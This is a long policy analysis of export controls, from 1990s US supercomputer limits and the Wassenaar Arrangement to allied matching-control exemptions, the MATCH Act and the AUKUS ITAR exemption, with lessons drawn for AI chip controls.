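China allowed no visits to check on exported computers until June 1998. After that it allowed them only for sales with a Chinese end-user certificate, which the US government did not require exporters to obtain until February 1999. By January 2002 the Commerce Department still had more than 700 checks to complete in China.

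Commerce reported that all 104 completed visits were favourable. This is weak evidence of compliance because China, the largest buyer, had let inspectors see only one machine. The 104 also exclude an unfinished check that Commerce disclosed in the same report. In that case, a distributor had sold two computers to a military buyer, apparently in breach of US rules. Even a completed visit mainly confirmed where a computer was, and experts at the US nuclear laboratories told GAO that a buyer could easily hide how it used the machine.

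Allies did not let American inspectors in. Britain, France and Germany did the checks themselves and sent Washington the results. British and German officials also said they did not enforce American re-export rules on computers that had arrived without a licence. GAO could not establish whether any computers had been diverted from tier 1 countries.

### How officials justified the limits

The limits of 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS drew on a 1995 study that the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned from three Stanford University researchers. The researchers argued that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be too widespread by 1997 for any government to control, and that many American military programs ran on machines rated at about 7,000 MTOPS or at 10,000 and above.

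GAO found no data behind the claim that these computers were uncontrollable. The researchers had not estimated what control would cost. Neither they nor the Defense Department had assessed what China or Russia could do with the machines, though this was part of the researchers' assignment. Officials could not explain why they chose a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when the study considered even computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable.

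Commerce argued that military projects could do much of their work on ordinary computers. An Energy Department study of June 1998 partly supports this. It found that a new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on a personal computer, but that powerful computers would help China's nuclear programme more than any other country's, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests.

The justifications for later increases were no better. When the president raised the limit again in August 2000, his report to Congress covered 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers below the new level, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) criticised the next increase on similar grounds.

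### Why the limits kept rising

The US raised the licence-free limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 12,300 in July 1999, 20,000 in February 2000, 28,000 that August, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. The head of CCIA, a computer industry association, welcomed the 1999 increase as "a temporary reprieve". The US dropped the separate military limit in August 2000 and moved the tier 2 countries up to tier 1 in January 2001. China stayed in tier 3 throughout, but its licence-free limit in 2002 was 19 times South Korea's limit in 1996.

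The main reason was that ordinary processors kept getting faster. In August 2000 officials expected computers with eight standard processors and 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. By 2004 most new desktop PCs reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). Many of them would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rule.

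But officials sometimes raised the limit before the computers they cited were on sale. They justified the limit of 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten companies would sell servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors by early 2002. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO asked all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. The prediction had come from the industry, which wanted the higher limit.

Buyers could also get around the limits by linking many small computers, none of which needed a licence, into a powerful cluster. By early 2000 engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from standard parts, and GAO concluded that limits on individual machines could not keep that much computing power from countries of concern. But clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand, and a Defense Department analysis in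 2001 found that clusters did not match a single large computer. The limits could therefore still slow a weapons programme, even though they could not stop it from getting computing power.

Foreign supply is the least convincing reason for raising the limits. In 1998 the main competitors abroad were three Japanese companies, and Japan had similar controls. China's computers reached about 2,500 MTOPS, apart from a 13,000-MTOPS machine that US officials could not confirm. Japan sold no computers above 85,000 MTOPS to China, Russia or India in 2001. After the 2002 increase, America's partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, so American exporters faced looser rules than their competitors.

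The system ended gradually. From 20 March 2001, exporters no longer had to send advance notices, according to BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the computer provisions of the 1998 act. By 2006 the Wassenaar Arrangement had replaced MTOPS with a measure in teraflops, or trillions of operations per second.

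### How far the same reasons apply to AI chips

In *H200*, an essay critical of export controls, Lewis cites the MTOPS limit as a warning because buyers combined weaker chips and officials had to keep raising it. The comparison fits some of these problems better than others.

Some gaming cards already exceed the limit for AI chips, a TPP of 4,800, which BIS has used since October 2022. BIS responded with the licence exception for such cards and left the limit unchanged. A fixed limit is easier to defend for AI chips than it was for MTOPS, because AI developers compete with each other and an old chip puts them at a disadvantage, whereas a computer that can run a given weapons simulation can still run it ten years later. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that better algorithms will not change this, because developers with more computing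 power will probably stay ahead. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disagrees, arguing that algorithms, smuggling and weak enforcement have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint.

Clustering is a bigger problem now because AI developers routinely link thousands of chips. BIS's original 2022 rule also limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, nearly the same chips with slower connections, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). BIS extended the controls in October 2023, but Nvidia then sold China the weaker H20. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* reports that Tencent installed H20s in a facility that had trained a large model, very likely in breach of US limits on supercomputers.

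Replacing strong chips with weak ones takes a lot of hardware. To match the rack of 72 Rubin GPUs bound for Doha, a buyer would need about 6,300 chips just below the lower TPP limit of 1,600, plus the power and networking to run them. A cap on total computing power limits clustering more directly. The 1996 rule had no such cap, so a Chinese university could buy as many 7,000-MTOPS computers as it could afford. BIS now limits the volume of H200-class chips sold to China and the total TPP that Chinese companies can rent abroad.

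Foreign supply matters more than it did in the 1990s. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, written after BIS's January 2026 decision on the H200, estimates that the H200 has about 32% more processing power than China's best chip, the Huawei 910C. Since the H200 has about the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, the 910C's TPP is roughly 12,000, or two and a half times BIS's limit. Leaving aside how many it can produce, China can already make chips powerful enough to fall under US restrictions, though Nvidia's Rubin is almost twelve times as powerful as the 910C.

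Another test under US law is whether foreign suppliers can deliver enough to make the controls pointless, and so far they cannot. AI Frontiers estimates that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much AI computing power as China, and expects Huawei's chips to improve more slowly than Nvidia's. According to the Institute for Progress, Huawei also relied on chip parts and memory that it had stockpiled before the controls took effect. The United States and its partners now restrict advanced memory and chipmaking machines too, which makes it harder for China to expand production.

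This advantage may not last. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison with CoCom, argues that the Soviet economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained, while Chinese companies are building on theirs. If Huawei could one day supply large numbers of good chips to other countries, a buyer that failed an American allies-only test could order from China instead.

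## The Wassenaar Arrangement and the smaller groups formed around it

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996, the same year as the American computer tiers. CoCom's members had agreed in November 1993 to close CoCom and create a broader body. Six of the eight "cooperating countries" joined the talks in 1994. Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia followed in September 1995, so some of the embargo's former targets helped write the rules that replaced it. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), the members suspended their first plenary meeting in April 1996 because they could not agree. That July, 33 governments approved the final version of the rules.

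Wassenaar covers the same kinds of goods as CoCom, but its founding document rules out directing it against any state or group of states. Its members aim to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons. They keep common lists of goods and promise to control exports of everything on them, but each member decides alone whether to approve a sale. One government can still block a change to the lists, as in CoCom, but it can no longer block another member's sale.

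BIS introduced the US control on AI chips alone, not through the Wassenaar lists. Wassenaar is still relevant because it tested a different way of choosing partners and its deadlock led governments to turn to smaller groups.

### Who can join

Under Wassenaar's published admission criteria, members consider whether a country makes or exports arms or industrial equipment, and whether its own controls refer to the Wassenaar lists. They also consider whether it follows the rules of the groups that control nuclear, missile, chemical and biological technology, and whether its export controls are "fully effective". The criteria do not include a defence treaty. India, Ireland and South Africa are members, while Israel, Singapore and Taiwan are not.

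A country that meets the criteria can join only if every existing member agrees, including Russia, so Russia can keep a country out however good its controls are. Membership had grown to 41 by January 2015, and India became the 42nd member in December 2017. Israel and Singapore apply the Wassenaar lists without being members, so a country outside the arrangement does not necessarily have weak controls.

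Membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement is not strong evidence that a country has good export controls. Wassenaar has a small secretariat in Vienna but no inspectors, and its founding document has no procedure for expelling a member. Russia is still a member, although many other members now restrict most exports of advanced technology to it.

Wassenaar members have no right to buy controlled goods from each other, and the United States has never treated them all alike. It leaves some of them out of Country Group A:1, for example. *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, an archived American guide for exporters, describes a smaller group of favoured destinations for the most sensitive goods. The US barred exporters from using several licence exceptions for these goods, except for certain exports to the European Union, Japan and Canada.

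### What happens when a member refuses a licence

Wassenaar replaced CoCom's veto over sales with an exchange of information. Members report refused exports of most dual-use goods in batches twice a year, but report each refusal separately for goods on the "sensitive" and "very sensitive" lists.

Suppose a British company wants to sell a laser on the sensitive list to a research institute in China. Britain suspects a military use and refuses a licence on 1 March.

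1. Britain notifies the other members, preferably within 30 days and by 30 April at the latest. The notice describes the laser, names the buyer and any intermediaries, and gives the stated use and the reason for the refusal.
2. In June the institute orders the same kind of laser from a Swiss company. Swiss officials can check Britain's notice and ask for more details through diplomatic channels, but they do not have to refuse.
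3. If Switzerland approves the sale on 1 July, it has to tell all the other members by 30 August, because another member refused an essentially identical deal within the previous three years.

By the time Britain hears of the sale, the laser may have been in China for weeks. Britain can complain, and the prospect of a complaint may make Switzerland more careful, but no other member can stop the sale. For goods outside the two sensitive lists, Switzerland would not have to report approving a deal that Britain had refused.

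The notices cover only buyers in countries outside Wassenaar. Because Russia is a member, another member that refuses to sell it a sensitive laser has no duty to report the refusal. Russia also receives the notices about Chinese or Iranian buyers, with their names and addresses. Members keep this information confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often one government approves a sale that another has refused.

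### Japan removes South Korea from its trusted list

South Korea was a founding member of Wassenaar and belonged to the three other main export-control groups, but Japan still stopped treating it as a trusted export destination in 2019.

Japan had its own list of 27 trusted countries. Japanese exporters could send many controlled goods to these countries under a general licence that covered repeated shipments, and faced fewer checks on goods that were not on any control list. Turkey belonged to the same four groups as South Korea but was not on Japan's list, so membership alone was already not enough to get a country onto it.

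In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens. On 28 August it took South Korea off its trusted list. Japanese officials said that South Korea had too few staff working on export controls, that its law did not properly cover unlisted goods that could help make conventional weapons, and that the two governments had not held their regular talks on export controls for years. South Korea called the measures retaliation for an October 2018 ruling in which its Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans whom the company had forced to work during the Second World War. In September 2019 South Korea removed Japan from its own trusted list.

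The timing fits the South Korean explanation better. South Korea tightened its law and added staff in 2020, but Japan did not restore it to the list until 21 July 2023, a few months after a new South Korean government had offered to pay the compensation from a domestic fund. Japan could argue that it needed time to see the improved controls work, but it had trusted the weaker ones until 2019.

A chip rule based on Wassenaar membership would have kept South Korea eligible throughout this dispute. An American rule based on the country table that BIS publishes would have done the same, since South Korea is in all five columns from A:1 to A:5. A national list lets a government drop a country within weeks, which is useful if that country starts leaking chips, but the government can also drop it over an unrelated quarrel.

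### Russia's veto and the controls outside Wassenaar

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments still needed its consent to update the Wassenaar lists they used to restrict exports to Russia and other countries. Russia vetoed several additions. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how a growing number of states responded by introducing their own controls on the blocked items. Spain introduced controls on quantum computers in 2023, Britain in April 2024 and Canada that July. Governments had shared proposals to start from because they had already discussed the items in Wassenaar.

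The European Union found this harder, because its common list is supposed to follow what its members have accepted in the international groups. The European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour for how few changes those groups agreed in 2024. In May 2025 the member states got around the problem by telling the Commission that they had all accepted further controls, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", even though Wassenaar had not adopted them.

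The European Commission amended the EU's dual-use export control list on 8 September 2025, according to Helder's *EU updates dual use export control list*, written for the law firm Akin. The additions, which took effect that November, include quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* cites a Financial Times report that the Commission had not acted without international consensus since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A common EU list is simpler for exporters than separate national lists, though national governments still decide on individual licences.

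Russia is only one cause of delay. *Wassenaar Arrangement Under Strain* (Hamamoto, 2026) argues that 42 governments meeting in an annual plenary cannot keep up with technologies that change from month to month. If so, removing Russia would reduce vetoes, but the group would still act too slowly.

Wassenaar still works for less contentious goods. In December 2025 its members updated their controls on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites, and dropped controls on certain temperature sensors and underwater lights. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no new controls on chips or quantum computers. South Korea took over the chair in January 2026, and the members planned to meet again that December, for Wassenaar's thirtieth anniversary.

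The group of governments that adopted the blocked items has no charter, secretariat or published list of members. To find out whether a country belongs to it, an exporter has to check which countries other governments exempt from their controls.

### Exempting countries that adopt matching controls

The United States increasingly exempts countries from an export control if they have an equivalent one of their own. BIS took this approach to exports to Russia in February 2022. It extended its controls to many goods that foreign companies make with American technology, but exempted the EU's members, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand because they had promised similar measures. South Korea was slower to commit, but won an exemption within two weeks after announcing its own controls.

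Getting allies to match controls on chipmaking tools was harder, since China buys far more of them than Russia does. The most important of these tools are lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for them. ASML has never shipped its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, to China, but it has sold many deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines there. When BIS restricted exports of American chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell theirs.

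In late January 2023 the three governments reached an agreement but did not publish it. Japan began controlling exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July. It simplified licensing for exports to 42 countries and territories and required individual licences for the rest, which restricted exports to China without naming it. The Netherlands began to require licences for its more advanced DUV machines on 1 September.

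In October 2023, BIS claimed control over certain other DUV machines bound for advanced chip factories in China if they contained any American parts, unless the exporting country already controlled the machines. According to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis of US chip controls, BIS did this to force the Netherlands to expand its own controls. In September 2024, the Dutch government extended its controls to two older ASML models. ASML then applied to the Dutch government, rather than the US government, for licences to export them.

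The effect of these controls is hard to judge. Between early 2022 and early 2024, the average price of China's imported lithography systems rose by more than 200%, while ASML's average price for its non-EUV machines rose by about 20%. Rhodium Group concludes that China was buying more advanced models. Average prices for several kinds of chipmaking tool peaked in late 2023 and then levelled off, which Rhodium Group takes as a sign that the joint controls had at least partly worked. But Chinese companies had been stockpiling, so they may also have needed fewer advanced machines by then.

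Also in September 2024, BIS turned the replacement test into a standing licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. At the same time, BIS put quantum computers, some chipmaking tools and several other technologies under worldwide licence requirements. Exporters can ship one of these items without a licence to any country that BIS has found to have an equivalent control on it. BIS lists the eligible countries for each item. The first list included Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain, though not all of them for every item, and again omitted South Korea. Because a country can qualify for quantum computers but not for etching machines, eligibility is a much narrower form of trust than membership in a Country Group.

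### Who was exempt in December 2024

On 2 December 2024 BIS extended its controls to more chipmaking tools that foreign companies make abroad. A single chip made with American technology can bring a foreign machine under the rule, and almost every modern machine contains such a chip. BIS exempted tools from 33 countries: 25 of the EU's 27 members (all but Cyprus and Malta), Australia, Britain, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland.

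A Japanese company that wanted to sell an advanced etching machine to a chip factory in Shanghai needed a licence only from its own government. A South Korean company selling the same machine also needed one from BIS, until South Korea adopted matching controls and regained what Rhodium Group calls its "licensing sovereignty".

| Country | Defence treaty with the US | Wassenaar member | Exempt in December 2024 |
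|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switzerland | No | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | No |
| Israel | No | No | No |
| Malaysia | No | No | No |
| Singapore | No | No | No |
| Taiwan | No | No | No |

Neither a defence treaty nor Wassenaar membership explains this list, since South Korea had both and was left out, while neutral Switzerland was exempt. Matching controls do not fully explain it either, because Japan and the Netherlands had largely matched the American controls, but Rhodium Group notes that Germany had resisted doing so. BIS seems to have exempted Germany because it expected Germany to follow, and could withdraw the exemption if it did not. Many of the other exempt countries make no such tools, so their exemption was mostly symbolic.

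The rule also closed a gap that some US toolmakers were using. They had set up subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, run by non-American managers, to keep selling to advanced Chinese factories. Since neither country was exempt, the subsidiaries' tools now needed American licences. Exempting those two countries without matching controls would have left this route open, which is a fair argument for judging a country by its export rules rather than its friendship with the United States.

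### The MATCH Act

The 2024 exemptions were executive decisions that BIS could change. A bill in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would make the replacement test mandatory for chipmaking tools and set a deadline. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the bill as part of a dispute within Washington, in which Congress tried to write its own controls because the Trump administration had not substantively updated the existing ones since December 2024 and had considered relaxing them.

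The bill defines an ally unusually broadly. An "allied supplier country" is any country that makes the tools in question and is not a "country of concern", a category that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A country can qualify without a treaty, title or place in a Country Group. If Malaysia or Switzerland makes such a tool, it counts as an ally and has to match the American controls.

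US officials would first list the tools and the Chinese factories to restrict, then ask each allied supplier to adopt two kinds of control. One would block sales of the listed tools to all of China. The other would block sales of a wider range of goods to the listed factories and require licences for servicing equipment there. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a factory cut off from both may gradually produce less with the machines it already owns.

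The two chambers began with different timetables, in the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026):

| Step | Senate bill | House committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Officials identify tools and factories | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Allies must have matching controls | Within 150 days | Within 240 days |
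| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| US controls return if an ally weakens its own | Within 60 days of that finding | Within 60 days of that finding |

An ally could get an extension only if it was already taking concrete steps to comply. If it missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to tools made by the ally's companies. Commerce could do this by claiming jurisdiction over the tools or by restricting the American parts inside them. This is a credible threat to ASML, which gets light sources for its machines from a subsidiary in San Diego. Once the ally adopted matching controls, Commerce could lift the American ones.

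The text that Congress put into its annual defence bill in December 2026 gives allies 150 days and expires after five years, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026). It exempts factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies. The Senate bill had limited this exemption to existing factories, which would cover the large memory plants that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China.

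The deadline is short even for a willing government. After the January 2023 agreement, Japan took almost six months to bring its controls into force and the Netherlands took about seven. Under the Senate timetable, allies might not know exactly which tools to control until day 60, which would leave them 90 days to change their laws. But a longer deadline would give Chinese companies more time to stockpile.

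### How much choice the allies have

FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, argues that it would bring Dutch, Japanese and other suppliers into line with restrictions that American companies already face. The argument is partly about security, since a control achieves little if China can buy an equivalent machine from someone else. It is also commercial. The House version forbids Commerce to extend the deadline in any way that would harm American companies' technology leadership over their allied competitors.

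The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's extraterritorial reach. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" in a statement to Politico, quoted in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce the bill if it passed. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that he also sought support from other European governments, and that ten Dutch lawmakers wanted the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions.

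ASML argues that the bill would backfire. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that limits on sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, as China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025. But Rhodium Group found that by late 2024 the combined sales of China's five largest listed toolmakers had grown by at least 30% a year for nine quarters in a row. China was already spending heavily to replace foreign tools, so it is hard to say how much of this growth the controls caused.

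The replacement test does leave a country some control, because its own officials handle the licences under its own law and its companies do not have to apply to Washington. The United States also benefits, because governments have more reason to enforce their own laws than American re-export rules, which Britain and Germany did not enforce for some computers in the 1990s.

How voluntary it is for a country to match American controls depends on what happens if it refuses. Under the September 2024 exception, it mainly faces licence requirements on certain goods it buys from the United States. Under the December 2024 rule, its companies need American permission to sell their own machines to China. BIS chose which countries to exempt, so a government could negotiate, and Germany got an exemption before it had complied. The MATCH Act would remove most of that discretion by requiring American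 officials to impose the controls if an ally did not match them in time, whatever else the ally had offered.

Unlike CoCom's members, the allies would also have no veto over what went on the list. American officials would review it every year, and each ally would have to match any changes or lose its exemption. The Senate bill calls a diplomatic agreement the best route and asks officials to consider "positive incentives", but it specifies none, and the penalty for failing to agree is automatic.

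A similar test would be harder to apply to buyers of AI chips. The Netherlands can match an American control on lithography machines because Dutch companies make and export them. Most countries that buy AI chips make none, so to match American controls they would have to control re-exports and decide who may rent the chips remotely. American officials could quickly read those rules, but they would also have to find out whether the countries enforced them.

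## The AUKUS arms-trade exemption: allies whose controls had to be certified

The MATCH Act would require American officials to judge whether an ally's export controls match America's. They have already made a similar judgement about Australia's and the United Kingdom's controls on weapons. In 2023 Congress agreed to exempt much of the commercial arms trade with both countries from licensing if the president first certified that their export controls were comparable to American ones.

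The AUKUS exemption covers defence goods and services, but not AI chips, which fall under the Commerce Department's rules. An allies-only chip rule could include the same kind of check on an ally's controls, and the AUKUS case gives an idea of how long that takes and what the ally has to do.

### Why close allies needed licences

Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department controls the weapons, military equipment and technical data on the US Munitions List. An American company generally needs a licence to sell anything on the list directly to a foreign customer, even one in a country that has a defence treaty with the United States, such as Britain or Australia.

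Congress also made exceptions hard to grant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026), the president can normally exempt a country only under a binding agreement that obliges it to have export controls "at least comparable" to those of the United States. Treaties that came into force in 2012 and 2013 gave Australia and Britain a partial alternative, letting approved companies in both countries receive some defence goods without a licence. But the treaties excluded certain goods, and they covered less as the Obama administration moved items from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's.

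Canada has an older exemption, but in April 1999 the State Department removed several kinds of goods from it in response to what it described as unauthorised exports and re-exports. Canada agreed that October to improve its controls, and the State Department expanded the exemption again in 2001.

The pressure to exempt Australia and Britain came from AUKUS, a partnership they announced with the United States in September 2021. Its first "pillar" is to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and its second is to jointly develop other military technology, including AI, quantum technology and hypersonic weapons. Engineers on joint projects constantly exchange designs, and each exchange could need an American licence. Licences could take up to 18 months, according to Australian Defence Magazine.

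### What officials compared

The defence act that Joe Biden signed on 22 December 2023 used the existing comparability standard, which the Arms Export Control Act spells out. A comparable system has to:

- require American approval before anyone re-exports American defence goods to a third country;
- get binding commitments from end users;
- include a watch list or something like it, and the sharing of trade records with American investigators;
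- have a list of controlled defence goods.

A second group of elements includes controls on arms brokers and on technology sent electronically or shared with foreign nationals. Congress required Australia and Britain to meet all of the first group and part of the second. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that each country also had to offer American companies a comparable exemption from its own controls.

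In December 2023, Britain brought its National Security Act into force, which strengthened protections against the disclosure of defence information. It also extended its export controls to some kinds of sensitive information. In March 2024, Australia passed two laws that introduced controls on defence services, the re-export of goods originally from Australia, and the disclosure of controlled technology to certain foreigners inside the country. A company may now need a permit, for example, to show a design to a foreign engineer in its Melbourne office.

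The State Department had to report to Congress every four months on the two countries' progress. In April 2024, it declined to certify either of them (Harris 2024, *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?*). James Risch, the top Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called that decision "deeply misguided". The State Department replied that it wanted to consult industry first.

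The Commerce Department took a more favourable view at about the same time. On 19 April the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) removed many of its licence requirements for Australia and Britain, and said that both had "robust export control systems". The two departments probably differed because the bureau could rely on its own judgement, while the State Department had to certify that each country met a list of conditions in the law, including the reciprocal exemption.

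Britain then published an open licence for AUKUS trade, and Australia created a national exemption. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption*, describes these steps as meeting the remaining requirements. The State Department certified both countries on 15 August 2024, three days before its next report was due, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

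The check itself took less than eight months, but it ended almost three years after the AUKUS announcement. That was still quick compared with the Cold War, when presidents never certified any CoCom member under a similar provision. The 2023 act left less room for delay because it required officials to keep explaining themselves to Congress and to grant the exemption once they had certified a country.

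### Sending gearbox drawings to Adelaide

Suppose an American company wants to send drawings of an armoured vehicle's gearbox to a manufacturer in Adelaide. It can do so without a licence if the transfer meets the conditions in the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), the interim rule that created the exemption, and in the final version of December 2025:

1. **Territory.** The drawings must go to, or stay within, the physical territory of the three countries. A server in Sydney counts.
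2. **Users.** The American company must have registered with the State Department, and the Adelaide company must be on a list of "Authorized Users". So must any freight forwarder or subcontractor with access to controlled material.
3. **Technology.** The drawings must not be on the Excluded Technology List.
4. **Value.** The deal must be worth less than the amount at which the State Department has to notify Congress, and must not involve making "significant military equipment" abroad.
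5. **Records.** The sender must record the details of the transfer and name the person responsible for it.

American officials refused to accept Australian or British record-keeping in place of their own, even though they had just found the two countries' controls comparable. A December 2025 amendment, listed in the U.S. Code's *Control of arms exports and imports*, ended the duty to notify Congress about exempt transfers, which had been part of the reason for the value limit. The limit was still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation among Australia, the United Kingdom* in June 2026.

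The Adelaide company can pass the drawings on to an authorised user in Bristol without a licence, but it needs American approval to send them to Japan. The same applies to the gearboxes it makes from them, because anything a company produces with exempt American know-how also falls under ITAR.

To join the list, a British company first sends the Ministry of Defence an expression of interest from a senior official. The ministry and the State Department then vet the company together, paying particular attention to the risk of diversion, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2024). One commenter on the rule objected to the State Department vetting companies that the British or Australian government had already vetted, but the department insisted on approval by both sides. American companies only have to register with their own government. The United States does not tell Britain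 or Australia how many have done so, according to a British minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Eagle, *AUKUS*, 2025).

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* lists what the exemption excludes, including missile technology, goods with certain anti-tamper features, naval nuclear propulsion, submarine quieting and some methods for designing crewed submarines. AUKUS is best known for its submarines, so the exemption leaves out some of the technology the partners most want to share. They can still use licences, or a separate exemption for projects under government agreements.

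### Results and complaints

Enrolment started slowly. Airforce Technology reported ministerial figures, apparently from May 2025, showing 98 approved British entities and another 171 in process. By the end of that year Britain and Australia had more than 700 authorised users, according to the US State Department's final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). Companies were still joining in November 2026, when the battery developer Gelion announced in *AUKUS approval strengthens defence market access* that its Australian subsidiary had become an authorised user. Gelion expected fewer licensing delays and faster qualification with defence contractors.

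The State Department expected "far fewer" licence applications but gave no count of those avoided. It checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain against the excluded list and found that the list would have kept about 18% of them out of the exemption. Some of the other 82% may also have needed a licence, because they involved companies that were not authorised users or deals above the value limit.

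For the 18%, the department took an average of 16.6 days to process a request. That must have made the excluded list less of a burden, but it also gave companies less reason to learn a new system. From September 2024 the department fast-tracked all licence applications for both countries, including those for goods that companies could have sent under the exemption. It later limited the fast track to exports that could not use an exemption.

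The American and Australian governments apparently think companies use the exemption too little. In February 2026 senior officials from the two countries exchanged letters encouraging companies to use exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026). Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a House of Commons Defence Committee report, lists low uptake by British companies, especially small ones, among the problems.

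The exemption also does not apply to most of the arms trade with Australia. A State Department official testified in 2023 that the "vast majority" of that trade takes place through sales between governments, which ITAR does not cover. In January 2026, another official told the Congressional Research Service (2026) that the department was not changing the process for those sales for either Australia or the United Kingdom.

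Companies complained about the list of excluded technologies in their comments on the rule. One objected that the entry on submarine technology would disrupt work under both pillars of AUKUS. The State Department kept the entry, arguing that it still had to review exports of such critical technology. Others asked the three governments to align their lists, because Australia and Britain each have their own. The department agreed to try but said differences in national law would prevent a perfect match. Two commenters called the list burdensome without naming an entry they considered too broad.

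Congress has since told the State Department to review the list every year for five years, then every three years, and to justify each addition or removal. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, wants Congress to shorten the list for AUKUS and any similar later agreements.

The department was more flexible about territory. Companies had pointed out that they could not use the exemption to support the three countries' forces deployed elsewhere, and in December 2025 the department added a second exemption for contractors who work with those forces on site. But it rejected a proposal to let companies re-export goods to NATO members and other close partners without its approval.

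The published figures, including the number of enrolled companies, do not show whether exempt goods have stayed with authorised users. Readers therefore cannot tell from them whether two commenters who opposed the exemption were right to fear unsecured trade in weapons.

### The Commerce Department's shortcut

In April 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its own export controls for Australia and Britain without requiring certification or a list of authorised users. It gave the two countries nearly the same treatment as Canada, and ended licence requirements for many less sensitive military items, missile-related goods and satellite parts. BIS had been issuing more than 1,800 licences a year to export such goods to the two countries.

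BIS expected about 1,800 fewer applications a year. At its estimate of 29.4 minutes per application, that saves 882 hours of form-filling, less than half a year's work for one person. Companies presumably benefit more from no longer having to wait for an answer.

This change did not open up the AI chip trade either, because British and Australian buyers already had access. In mid-2024 an American company needed a licence to send a hunting rifle to Britain, but not to ship Nvidia H100s to a British-owned data centre in Manchester.

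### Could the same test work for thirty countries?

Australia and Britain were easy cases. Both belonged to all four main export-control groups, had defence-trade treaties with the United States, and were willing to change their laws to get the exemption. Many other allies would start with fewer of these advantages. A country that buys AI chips but makes none would also have little to offer in return, since American chip buyers would gain nothing from a reciprocal exemption.

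Vetting companies could take longer than comparing laws. The State Department and its partners approved about 700 users in the exemption's first 16 months. If thirty countries each had 350 users, half the combined Australian and British total, vetting all 10,500 would take 20 years at that pace. It could take much less time, because the pace also depended on how many companies applied, and far fewer companies run large data centres than supply parts for weapons. A government could also vet only the largest buyers, much as the United States relies on approved entities in the United Arab Emirates. But if it vetted everyone who rents the chips remotely, the list could be longer than the one for weapons.

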